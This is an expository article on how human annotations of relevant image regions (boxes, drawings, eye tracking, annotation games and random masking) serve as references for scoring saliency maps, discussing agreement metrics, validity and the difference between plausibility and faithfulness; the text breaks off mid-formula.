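# Human Annotations of Relevant Image Features as a Reference for Judging Model Reasoning

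## How human annotations are used to score a model's reasoning

Human annotations of relevant image features record which parts of an image people marked, looked at or uncovered as important for a task. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable, use these relevance annotations to judge a model's reasoning. They estimate which parts of an image influenced the model's output and score how much those parts overlap with the annotated ones. Many of them treat a high score as evidence that the model decides "for the right reasons" and a low score as a warning. They apply the method to ordinary photographs, medical scans and models that answer questions about pictures.

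An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "malignant" and "benign". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Developers fit the classifier to a large set of labelled pictures and then report its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly.

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show how it arrived at its labels. MIT News gives the example of a model that correctly calls a skin lesion cancerous because of an unrelated blip on the clinical photo. Such a blip is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the shortcut works on them too. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, describes digit and smile classifiers built with deliberate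 shortcuts and points out that such models can equal or beat sound ones on the test set. Developers can expose a shortcut by assembling a second test set without it, but they have to suspect it first. With human annotations, nobody needs to guess the shortcut in advance, because reliance on anything outside the region the annotators marked lowers the model's score.

### Saliency maps and reference masks

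Comparing a model's reasoning with human annotations requires an estimate of which parts of the image the model used. A saliency map provides this estimate by giving each pixel a number for how much it influenced the model's output. The simplest kind, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), uses plain gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. *Grad-CAM* (2016) instead takes gradients at the final convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a small grid of features, and uses them to weight that grid. The weighted grid is then enlarged to the size of the image, which produces a smooth, coarse map. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides patches of the image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

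Scoring a model's reasoning also requires a reference mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel that counts as important and a 0 everywhere else. Researchers often build this mask without asking anyone which pixels matter. Bang and colleagues used the boxes that already surround objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For handwritten digits they used the white pixels, and for smiles a region around two recorded mouth points. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight annotated datasets, and in three of them the mask is the outline of the foreground object. Its lung-scan masks, by contrast, combine the markings of up to four radiologists per scan, and a pixel counts as important if at least half of them included it.

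### Two agreement scores and a worked example

An agreement score measures how closely a model's important regions match the reference mask. The two most familiar are intersection over union (IoU) and the pointing game.

IoU compares two regions, so the researcher first has to cut the saliency map down to one by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. Bang and colleagues kept plain-gradient values more than one standard deviation above the mean, and Grad-CAM values above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Write G for the pixels in the mask and S for the pixels that survive the threshold. Then

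IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

where the bars count pixels. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0, when the regions do not touch, to 1, when they are identical.

The pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced, needs no threshold:

PG = 1 if the highest pixel of the map lies in G, and 0 otherwise

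Over many images, the score is hits / (hits + misses).

In a 100-pixel image, a reference mask covers 20 pixels. One model's map keeps 20 pixels, 10 of them inside the mask. The map and mask together cover 30 pixels, so the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33. A second model's map keeps only 5 pixels, all inside the mask, so its IoU is 5/20, or 0.25. The second map scores lower even though it stays entirely within the mask, because IoU also depends on how much of the mask the map fills. Both maps can win the pointing game if the first one's peak is inside the mask. If the researcher loosens the threshold on the second map until it keeps 20 pixels, 15 of them inside the mask, its IoU rises to 15/25, or 0.60, although the model hasn't changed.

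Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, deal with part of this problem by reporting two further fractions next to IoU:

Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Ground truth coverage is the share of the mask that the map covers, and saliency coverage is the share of the map that lies in the mask. The half-overlapping map scores 0.50 on both. The 5-pixel map has a ground truth coverage of 0.25 and a saliency coverage of 1. These two scores describe it far better than its IoU of 0.25 does, because they show that it lies entirely within the mask. Which score matters depends on the task. *SIEVES* (2026) studies models that zoom in on part of a picture before they answer a question about it. A useful crop around a small object includes a lot of background, so its IoU with the object can be tiny even when it contains the whole object. *SIEVES*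 therefore scores containment, which is equivalent to ground truth coverage.

A hit rate in the pointing game means little without knowing how a method that ignores the picture would score on the same images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested such a baseline, which always points at the centre. On PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, it hit the target object 69.5% of the time, while one established saliency method, run on one of their three networks, scored 68.1%. The best result in the comparison was 85.1%. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre baseline dropped to 27.7%.

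Software details also affect the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a rule in Quantus, a widely used evaluation library, that counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lies in the mask. Methods that assign one value to a whole patch can have thousands of tied pixels. When the scorer instead picked one tied pixel at random, LIME and a similar patch-based method lost most of their advantage.

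Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied several of these choices together. They derived four masks from each marked region: the full region, its outline, a box and a point. They then scored four saliency methods in "hard" versions, which apply a threshold, and "soft" versions, which weight each pixel by its value in the map. Switching from soft to hard changed which mask type ranked first for three of the four methods on chest scans and for one on brain images. Pointing game scores barely changed with the threshold, while scores based on distance between regions changed the most. Agreement scores are hard to compare across studies when they are reported without their mask type, formula and threshold.

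### Sorting images from full match to full mismatch

Boggust and colleagues also used the three Shared Interest fractions to sort images. They combined the fractions with whether the model's prediction was correct and found eight recurring cases. Their ImageNet examples show how these cases vary.

| Case | Prediction | Overlap | What the map highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Nearly the whole box around a trailer truck |
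| Sufficient subset | Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Mostly the tyre of a tractor |
| Context dependent | Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | A streetcar and the tracks around it |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | A helmet, for "snowmobile" |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | A "moped" that the model called a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | The faces of two dogs sitting in a "shopping cart" |
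| Context confusion | Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | A trailer truck and a field, for which the model answered "harvester" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A church behind a "moped" |

A mismatch can result from a flawed annotation. Boggust and colleagues note that a sufficient subset may mean that the mask includes unnecessary pixels, or that the model relies on a part of the object that won't help it classify other images. The moped example is a labelling problem, since the two class names are nearly interchangeable.

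A dermatologist reviewed a melanoma classifier in a 30-minute test of the sorting on a real decision. Outlines of the lesions served as masks. In some correct predictions with low overlap, the map fell on artefacts in the photograph, which appeared only in benign pictures in this dataset. After seeing how many such cases there were, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model." The dermatologist took a different view of maps that covered the lesion and some of the skin around it. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible pigment, so perhaps the model was picking up changes that doctors miss. In both groups the map included areas outside the mask, and it took medical knowledge to tell them apart. This was one session with one expert, so it illustrates how people use the scores but doesn't show how often they judge correctly.

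### From single images to a grade for the model

Bang and colleagues go from single images to a whole model by averaging. They call the result explanation alignment:

EA = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

Here Aᵢ is the agreement score for image i, computed with either IoU or the pointing game, and n is the number of images. With the pointing game, EA is the share of images whose map peaks inside the mask. The proposal is to report EA alongside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons.

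Bang and colleagues computed the measure for 195 ImageNet classifiers. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the choice between them hardly affects a comparison of models. The saliency method has a much larger effect. Average IoU was between 0 and 0.2 with plain gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so they advise comparing models only under the same saliency method. Even then, scores for transformers are not comparable with those for convolutional networks, because transformers cut an image into square patches and tend to produce blocky gradient maps.

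This use of the scores reverses an older one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed the pointing game to compare saliency methods, holding the network fixed and keeping its classification accuracy out of the score. Bang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to compare networks, holding the saliency method fixed. Their comparison assumes that the saliency map shows what the network relied on, which is what the older use tests. Ranking saliency methods as explanations, in turn, assumes that the network relies on the marked object, which is what Bang and colleagues measure. A low score could therefore result from either a bad model or a bad map.

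### How common the practice is

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models, published at twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 181 (58%) evaluated the method quantitatively. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) reports that 62 of those 181 papers (34.3%) scored explanations by plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people find reasonable. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. None of the other eleven criteria in the review was more common than plausibility.

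The count covers text and tables as well as images, so it does not give the share for image models alone. Nauta and colleagues also excluded studies that used explanations to investigate a model, including whether it was right for the right reasons. The 62 papers evaluated explanation methods instead.

A newer review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when it sorted the methods for evaluating explanations proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. Methods in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with a dataset whose expected answers were either annotated or built in synthetically. Methods in the next largest, with 75, alter the input in the order of importance the explanation gives and record how the output changes.

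### From a marked region to a verdict on reasoning

In psychological and educational testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. The same concept applies to using an agreement score to judge a model's reasoning. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI tools, stresses that validity belongs to the interpretation, not the test. For example, an IoU of 0.6 can be good evidence that a saliency map locates tumours but poor evidence that a classifier diagnoses them soundly.

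The same paper names two standard threats to validity, and both apply here. A score may leave out part of what it should measure. For example, IoU measures where the model's evidence is but not what information the model used from that location. A score may also depend on something irrelevant, as the pointing game score does when large objects are in the middle of the image.

Reliability, which is separate from validity, is the extent to which repeated or independent annotations give the same result. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people and AI use together, also counts consistency across versions of an evaluation and among its components as reliability. If two radiologists outline the same nodule differently, the same saliency map can get a different score depending on which outline is used. Agreement between annotators does not establish that the annotations are valid.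 For example, ten people could trace the same outline of a dog without showing which part of the dog identifies its breed.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed examining validity by writing out every inference between the raw observation and the conclusion, and asking for evidence for each. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. For relevance annotations, four inferences lead from "people marked this region" to "the model reasons correctly".

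1. **The annotation captures relevance.** The marked pixels have to be the ones that matter for the task. A box around a truck records where the truck is, and it includes some road. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which uses boxes and masks in its own tests, states plainly that they record the location of a target and serve only as a proxy for the evidence behind a prediction.
2. **The map captures the model's use.** The saliency map has to show what influenced the output. Nauta and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture and has no connection with the model. A map of that sort can fit an object's outline well.
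3. **The same region means the same reason.** A person and a model can use the same pixels differently. Bang and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises apples by their red colour alone. Its map would sit squarely on the apple. In the shopping-cart picture, the important pixels lay inside the box around the cart, and they belonged to dogs.
4. **The model ought to use what people use.** Even with the other three in place, a low score counts against a model only if departing from human practice is a fault. The dermatologist thought it was one when the model used artefacts, and was not so sure when it used the surrounding skin.

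Whether an overlap score is valid depends on what it is used to judge. In a well-known example, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A saliency map highlights the snow, so it overlaps little with an outline of the animal. The low score is a correct judgement of the classifier but a wrong judgement of the saliency method, because the map accurately shows what the classifier used.

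Published guides sometimes count overlap with human annotations as a measure of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), for example, lists the pointing game, IoU and both coverage fractions as fidelity measures, alongside tests that delete pixels and record the change in output. Deletion tests give direct evidence of whether the map shows what the model used, but overlap with a mask does so only if independent evidence shows that the model uses the marked region.

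## What different annotation procedures measure

Whether a relevance annotation captures relevance depends on the instructions annotators received. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas during scene classification*, tracked people's eyes while they sorted photographs into categories, and later had the same people draw around the area that mattered most. In pictures of lighthouses, people drew closely around the lighthouse, but they had also looked at boats. A model that relied on the boats would therefore score better against a mask made from the gaze data than against one made from the drawings, although papers often call both records "human attention".

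### Object boxes and segmentation masks

An annotator makes an object box by drawing a tight rectangle around an object, and a segmentation mask by tracing the object's outline. Both record where the object is, and every pixel inside counts equally.

An object's outline can mislead about which features people use to recognise it. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) reports a recognition game in which the frame of a pair of glasses was more important for recognising them than the lenses. The outline includes both, and the lenses usually take up more of the area. A model that relied on the frame, as people did, would therefore have a lower IoU with the outline because it left out the lenses.

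Some categories have no single object to outline. Müller and colleagues included deserts and wheat fields, which people recognise mainly from the layout and colours of the whole scene. They also included offices and dining rooms, where the combination of objects matters.

### Regions drawn on request

Researchers can also ask people directly to mark the parts of an image that matter for recognition. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018), ten people viewed 100 ImageNet pictures on a tablet and outlined the area "most important to recognizing the object", or the part without which they could not recognise it. Each outline marks points as either inside or outside the area. Adding up the ten outlines gives a graded map, with higher values where more people included that part of the picture.

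That instruction contains two different requests, because the most important part of an object may not be indispensable. A cat's head may be the most important part for recognising it, yet someone who sees only the body and tail may still recognise a cat. Mohseni and Ragan didn't remove any parts to test whether people could still recognise the object, so the drawings record what people believe to be important.

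Mohseni and Ragan also trimmed every drawing to the exact outline of the object to correct for shaky hands, which removed any background that an annotator had included on purpose. Compared with these annotations, LIME's explanations had a precision of 0.39, which is roughly the share of LIME's highlighted pixels that lay in the annotated area. Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low figure to irrelevant regions in LIME's explanations, but the trimming had made all background count as irrelevant.

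Drawing is least informative for a picture such as a desert. In Müller and colleagues' study, some participants selected all the sand, some selected an arbitrary small patch, and many did something in between. A model that used one patch of sand would score zero against an annotator who had marked a different one. Together, the drawings covered 60.5% of the average landscape and 73.7% of the average indoor scene, compared with 14.3% of the average picture of a single object. Müller and colleagues suggest that drawing may be suitable only where there is an obvious correct answer.

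### Uncovering a blurred image to answer a question

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture, so the relevant region depends on the question. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of someone playing a racket sport. People uncovered the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket for "Which game is being played?"

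These maps come from VQA-HAT, a dataset that Das and colleagues built by having online workers rub the mouse over regions of blurred pictures to sharpen them. Each stroke made the region sharper. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and compared them by showing the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people, who had to answer the question.

| What the annotator saw | Accuracy of the second group |
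|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture, question and answer | 71.2% |

A further group, who saw the original pictures, reached 80.0%.

In the version without the answer, annotators sometimes stopped too early. Das and colleagues give the example of a picture of three players and a question about how many are visible. An annotator might sharpen an area with two players, answer "2" and never uncover the third. Das and colleagues therefore chose the version that gives annotators the answer but not the original picture. Annotators were told to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer the question. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 question-image pairs from the training set and 1,374 from the validation set.

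Such a map is meant to mark a sufficient region, a part of the image that is enough by itself to reach the right answer. The 78.7% is fairly good evidence that the maps come close to this, but it doesn't show that the marked region is necessary. Das and colleagues point out that any larger region containing it is also sufficient, and that people could probably still answer with random pixels blacked out.

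The second group also saw the rest of the picture blurred, and no group saw only the blurred picture. Some of the 78.7% may therefore come from information that the map leaves out. In the racket picture, an annotator could recognise a tennis court from its blurred colours and lines, and then sharpen only the player and the racket. The court would have helped with the answer but would be missing from the map. Linsley and colleagues made this objection to an earlier game that used blurred pictures.

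### Revealing parts so that a partner can recognise the object

Linsley and colleagues avoided the problem in their own game, Clicktionary, by starting from a blank picture. One player, the teacher, sees the whole photograph and drags the mouse across it. This reveals 18-by-18-pixel squares of the 300-by-300-pixel photograph to the other player, the student, who types guesses until one is right. Pairs score better the fewer squares they need, so the teacher has a reason to begin with the most telling part. The output is the average number of times teachers revealed each pixel. It measures what people expect to help someone else, and a correct guess confirms that the parts revealed by then were enough.

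The rules of the game affect the maps. After the first click, squares keep appearing under the teacher's cursor until the student answers, and each one has to be close to the one before. This stops teachers from scattering squares across the picture, but it also means that showing two separate parts requires revealing whatever lies between them. Skill also affects the maps. When Linsley and colleagues divided the pairs by how many squares they needed, the maps from the more efficient pairs concentrated on fewer spots.

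Clicktionary needs two people online at once, which limited it to a few hundred pictures. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced a larger game, ClickMe, which replaced the student with a neural network. The player sees a picture with its category written above it and paints the most informative parts. The network receives only those parts and has seven seconds to recognise the object. The sooner it does, the more points the player gets. The game collected 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures from 1,235 people.

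The ClickMe data give little sign that players learned to paint what helped their network partner instead of what would help a person. Players didn't know how their painting appeared to the network, and the 200 most active players had the same success rate in the first half of their rounds (53.64%) as in the second (53.61%). The network recognised the object in only about half of all rounds, and Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from the failed rounds too, so a ClickMe map records what a player expected to help, whether or not it did.

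ClickMe players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even when the face was not prominent, and on vehicles they favoured parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) also notes this preference for the "front" or "face" of objects, and adds that the maps contain little context. The focus on faces can make ClickMe misleading. For example, a model that identified a snake by the pattern on its body would score badly, although the pattern may be a better clue to the species than the face.

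### Eye tracking and its mouse-based substitute

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze rests and for how long. To turn these resting points, called fixations, into a map, researchers typically place a soft-edged spot on each one and add the spots up. Müller and colleagues also gave longer fixations more weight. People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so a fixation shows which part of the picture they were viewing in detail. It doesn't show whether that detail influenced their answer.

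Some fixations have little to do with the task. In the picture of the lighthouse with boats, for example, the boats attracted fixations but were not what made it a picture of a lighthouse. People tend to look at faces, at the centre of a picture, and at places where they expected to find something that was not there. Müller and colleagues add that people in a sorting task may move their eyes while trying to remember which key to press. Gaze can also leave out relevant areas, because people recognise many scenes at a glance, before moving their eyes.

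*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) describes an eye-tracking study of 20 people answering questions about pictures. It collected gaze during the task because passive viewing and mouse clicks made afterwards may not reflect attention during reasoning. The study also separates fixations that went with correct answers from those that went with wrong ones. This links gaze to performance only as a correlation, since someone may look at the right place because they have already worked out the answer.

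Eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, so SALICON, a dataset of about 10,000 photographs, uses mouse tracking instead. People see a blurred picture and move the cursor to wherever they want to look. They aren't asked to answer a question or name an object, so the output shows what attracts their interest. Researchers who compared mouse tracking with real gaze found that mouse tracking overestimates the relevant areas and misses scene context.

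Even so, other researchers use SALICON as a record of eye fixations. Knights (2026) does so in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* and finds a preference for living things. In 2,619 pictures with both animate and inanimate objects, average attention density was 0.45 on the animate objects and 0.37 on the inanimate ones. For a photograph labelled "couch" with a cat on the cushions, a SALICON map would probably show more attention on the cat than on the couch.

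### Random masking and causal evidence

In all of these procedures a person chooses what to mark, reveal or look at. In the "bubbles" method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published in 2001, a computer chooses at random. It covers a picture except for a few small windows in random positions, and the observer makes a judgement from what is left, such as whether a face is male or female. The positions change on every trial. After many trials, the researcher calculates for each pixel x

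P(x) = correct trials with x visible / all trials with x visible

Suppose an observer is right on 75% of all trials. A window showed the left eye on 200 trials, and the observer was right on 170 of them, so P is 0.85 for the left eye. A window showed part of the cheek on another 200 trials, and the observer was right on 150 of them, so P is 0.75 for that part of the cheek, the same as the overall rate. Seeing the eye helped, and seeing that part of the cheek made no difference.

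This is causal evidence about human vision because the windows are placed at random. Whether a window lands on the eye does not depend on the observer's alertness or beliefs about faces. Apart from chance, trials with a visible eye differ from the others only in what was visible, so any difference in accuracy comes from that. Drawings and gaze maps don't allow this comparison because they don't measure how well the person would have done without the marked part.

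The observer also doesn't have to explain anything. *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information* (Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin) presents this as a main advantage of the method, which it applies to judgements of a face's identity, gender and expression. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used the method with pigeons, which relied on some of the same features that people had used in an earlier study.

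Masking experiments can also test maps that came from another procedure. In the ClickMe paper, Linsley and colleagues had 120 people decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture showed an animal. Half of them saw only the regions ranked highest in ClickMe maps, and the other half saw only those ranked highest in SALICON maps, with varying amounts of the image visible. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the SALICON group did not reach its best until it saw the full image. This is causal evidence that the ClickMe regions are useful to people. The comparison favoured ClickMe, though, because SALICON's participants had no recognition task and the question was about animals, whose faces ClickMe players tend to select.

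Bubbles measures what recognition depends on when most of the picture is hidden, which may differ from what it depends on in normal viewing. In a photograph of a desert, small windows break up the overall layout that people normally use, so observers might depend on the edge of a dune, which they would hardly need in the full picture. Methods of this type also typically take thousands of trials per person, and Linsley and colleagues consider them impractical for objects that vary as much as those in ordinary photographs. That helps explain why the large datasets rely on people's choices.

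In *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, Kashef Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) propose a more direct test. They plan to show people only the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important to a model, and measure how well people recognise the object. So far they have tried this with a second network instead of people.

### What people can report about their own judgements

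In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

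Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by drawing on general theories about what ought to influence a choice. In support, they reported that people who had only read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as its participants. On this view, an explanation is accurate only when the theory behind it happens to be right.

The argument applies most directly to people who outline the part of a picture that led them to recognise it. Recognition takes a fraction of a second and leaves them little to observe, so they may outline a cat's face because it seems obvious that faces matter. Müller and colleagues share this worry, and suggest that people may mark the parts that define an object and leave out the context they needed, or mark far more of a landscape than they used.

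VQA-HAT offers some indirect support. Annotators who saw the original picture next to the blurred one had the most information but produced the least useful maps; the second group's accuracy with these maps was 71.2%. The annotators apparently misjudged what someone who couldn't see the original would need. Das and colleagues call this version of the task "fairly counterintuitive", so confusion about the instructions may also have contributed.

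The argument is weaker against annotations that don't report on the annotator's own mind. A Clicktionary teacher predicts something about another person, and the game tests that prediction. A radiologist who outlines a nodule describes what is in the scan, and other evidence can confirm that description regardless of how the radiologist noticed the nodule.

The shoppers' choice in the stocking experiment had a cause that hardly anyone would think of, but when people recognise a cat in a picture, the visible cat is almost certainly one of the causes, and they know this. Their drawings are therefore likely to be right about the main object. They are less trustworthy about which part of it was decisive and how much the background helped, the details that distinguish a good reference mask from a plain outline. Comparing people's drawings with their own bubbles results on the same photographs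 would test this directly.

### Different annotations of the same images

Several studies collected two or more kinds of annotation on the same images. Müller and colleagues ran the most systematic one, showing 25 participants 60 photographs divided equally between single objects, indoor scenes and landscapes. In the first round, participants only sorted the pictures. In the next, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most while sorting. In the last, they sorted the pictures and then drew around the most relevant area.

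| Annotations compared | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous and deliberate gaze (Müller and colleagues) | 60 | 0.73 |
| Deliberate gaze and drawing (Müller and colleagues) | 60 | 0.45 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing (Müller and colleagues) | 60 | 0.39 |
| Clicktionary and ClickMe (Linsley and colleagues) | 10 | 0.59 |
| Clicktionary and SALICON (Linsley and colleagues) | about 80 | 0.14 |

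The first three rows are Pearson correlations and the last two are rank correlations, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, changing the instruction for the same kind of measurement made less difference than changing from gaze to drawing. The lowest figure comes from comparing a recognition game with free viewing. In work on faces, however, researchers have found a strong correlation between eye movements and the information that the bubbles method identifies.

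Procedures can also agree because they both favour the centre of the picture. Das and colleagues compared the VQA-HAT maps with a program's predictions of where people look when they have no task, and found a rank correlation of 0.50. When they left out every map that correlated positively with a central blob, the correlation fell to −0.06. This exclusion puts the predictions at a disadvantage, because they also resemble a central blob (a correlation of 0.88). But the drop still suggests that much of the original agreement reflected where photographers place their subjects and where people look by habit.

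The choice of annotation has a large effect on a model's score. Müller and colleagues compared all three human maps with Grad-CAM maps from one network. The average correlation was 0.28 with spontaneous gaze and 0.54 with drawings, although the pictures and Grad-CAM maps were the same in both comparisons.

A further comparison used only the top 5% of each map and measured how much these areas overlapped. For single objects, Grad-CAM overlapped more with drawings (0.53) than with spontaneous gaze (0.40). For landscapes, the overlap was 0.06 with drawings and 0.13 with gaze, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. On the full maps, however, the correlation with drawings was as high for landscapes (0.55) as for objects. Someone could therefore use these results either to support or to deny the claim that the network "looks where people look".

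One weakness of the experiment is that every participant did the tasks in the same order, so they had seen each picture twice before they drew on it. Another is that the results come from a single network and a single saliency method. Grad-CAM maps and combined drawings both tend to be broad patches, while gaze maps consist of small spots, which may partly explain why the drawings correlated more strongly with Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues warn against choosing drawing as the better reference just because it agrees more with the model, since that would assume the similarity that the comparison is supposed to test.

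### Attention masks, object masks and user ratings

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) compared two kinds of reference mask with people's direct ratings of saliency maps. They first expanded the earlier tablet benchmark to 1,100 pictures. Ten online workers per picture circled the areas that "explain" the object, and the researchers again clipped the result to the object's outline. They call the combined map a human-attention mask.

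For the comparison, they took 100 photographs of cats and dogs and made a Grad-CAM map for each. They scored every map against the human-attention mask and against a plain object mask, with

score = 1 − (|S₁ − G₁| + |S₂ − G₂| + … + |Sₙ − Gₙ|) / n

Here Sᵢ is the value of the saliency map at pixel i, Gᵢ is the value of the mask there, and n is the number of pixels. Both values run from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means the map and mask are identical. Unlike IoU, this score needs no threshold. Separately, 200 online workers rated how well each map explained the object, on a scale from 1 to 10.

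Scores from the two masks correlated at 0.896. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with the human-attention scores and at 0.268 with the object-mask scores. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that human-attention masks contain information that object masks lack and are the more effective reference. The advantage is modest, since the squared correlations show that human-attention scores account for about 18% of the variation in ratings and object-mask scores for about 7%.

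Part of the high correlation between the two mask scores comes from the clipping. Both masks are 0 in the background, so background pixels, which make up most of a photograph with a small cat, contribute the same amount to both scores. The experiment therefore can't show how much the two references would differ if annotators could mark context.

The ratings are not a neutral standard either. Raters penalised maps more for missing part of the object than for including background. They also rated blocky LIME maps lower than smooth Grad-CAM maps, a difference that the mask scores did not explain. No map was rated below 3, even though some maps that highlighted only one of several animals scored under 0.3 against both masks. Mohseni and colleagues suspect bias or inattention, but these ratings may be reasonable, because one cat is enough to justify the label "cat".

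The raters could not know what the network had used, so their ratings measure plausibility. A mask that predicts those ratings better is a better measure of plausibility. Mohseni and colleagues say that their benchmark is not intended to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

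## Human relevance and the features a model used

Like people's ratings of saliency maps, an agreement score measures plausibility, with a reference mask in place of the rater. Jin and colleagues write both as

P = similarity(human explanation, model explanation)

The human explanation can be a reference mask and the model explanation a saliency map, with similarity measured by IoU or the pointing game. The model affects P only through the map, so anyone with the map and the mask can calculate P without the model. Measuring faithfulness requires the model, for example to record how its output changes when a highlighted region is removed.

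Plausibility and faithfulness go together only when the model relies on what people marked. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the combinations:

| What the model relies on | Saliency map | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| The marked region | Faithful | High |
| The marked region | Unfaithful | Low |
| Something else | Faithful | Low |
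| Something else | Unfaithful | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because an unfaithful map can highlight any part of the image, including the object. A model that recognises huskies by the snow could get a high score because its map wrongly highlights the dog.

### The argument that human explanations are not ground truth

Jin and colleagues start from the fact that a trained model contains errors, biases and shortcuts, and sometimes patterns that people have not yet discovered. The model may therefore reach a prediction in a way that no person would.

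They add that explanations exist partly to expose these departures. A doctor wants to know when to overrule the model, and a developer wants to find the shortcut before the model goes into use. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a peer reviewer or a red team (a group an organisation asks to attack its own software), both of which are useful because they find faults.

Plausibility gives no credit for finding features that a model used but people did not mark as relevant. If a classifier relies on the snow in a photo of a husky, a map that highlights the snow scores lower than one that highlights the husky. A researcher who picks the saliency method with the highest average score will therefore favour the one that does not highlight the snow. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility is not a valid measure of how well a method explains a model, and that human explanations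 are not the ground truth for such methods.

Jin and colleagues support this by arguing that a saliency method has to describe the model's own process, which a radiologist who outlines a tumour knows nothing about. They add that a trained model is only a simplified version of its training data and of what people know, and that it makes errors because it can't represent either in full. This is their answer to the possible objection that human knowledge is indirectly the model's source, since the model learned from labels that people supplied.

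### The 90% accurate model

Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that advises doctors and is right 90% of the time. Its developers have several explanation methods that do about equally well on other tests, and they choose the most plausible one. Its maps persuade doctors to accept 5 percentage points more of the model's advice than the runner-up would. Plausibility takes no account of whether the advice is right, so 10% of the additional advice is wrong, as it is in the rest:

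10% × 5 percentage points = 0.5 percentage points

In 1,000 cases, doctors accept 50 more recommendations, and 5 of these are wrong.

The example leaves out the other 45 cases, in which the advice is right. Whether patients are worse off depends on what the doctors would have decided without the extra persuasion. Doctors who are right 80% of the time would have got 40 of the 50 cases right, so accepting the advice gives 5 more correct decisions. Doctors who are right 96% of the time would have got 48 right, so accepting it gives 3 fewer.

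Jin and colleagues prove a more general result. If plausibility is independent of whether the model is right, the doctor and the model together can't be more accurate than the better of the two. Write m for the model's accuracy, h for the doctor's and a for the share of advice the doctor accepts. If acceptance is also unrelated to whether the doctor alone would have been right, the accuracy of the team is

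t = a × m + (1 − a) × h

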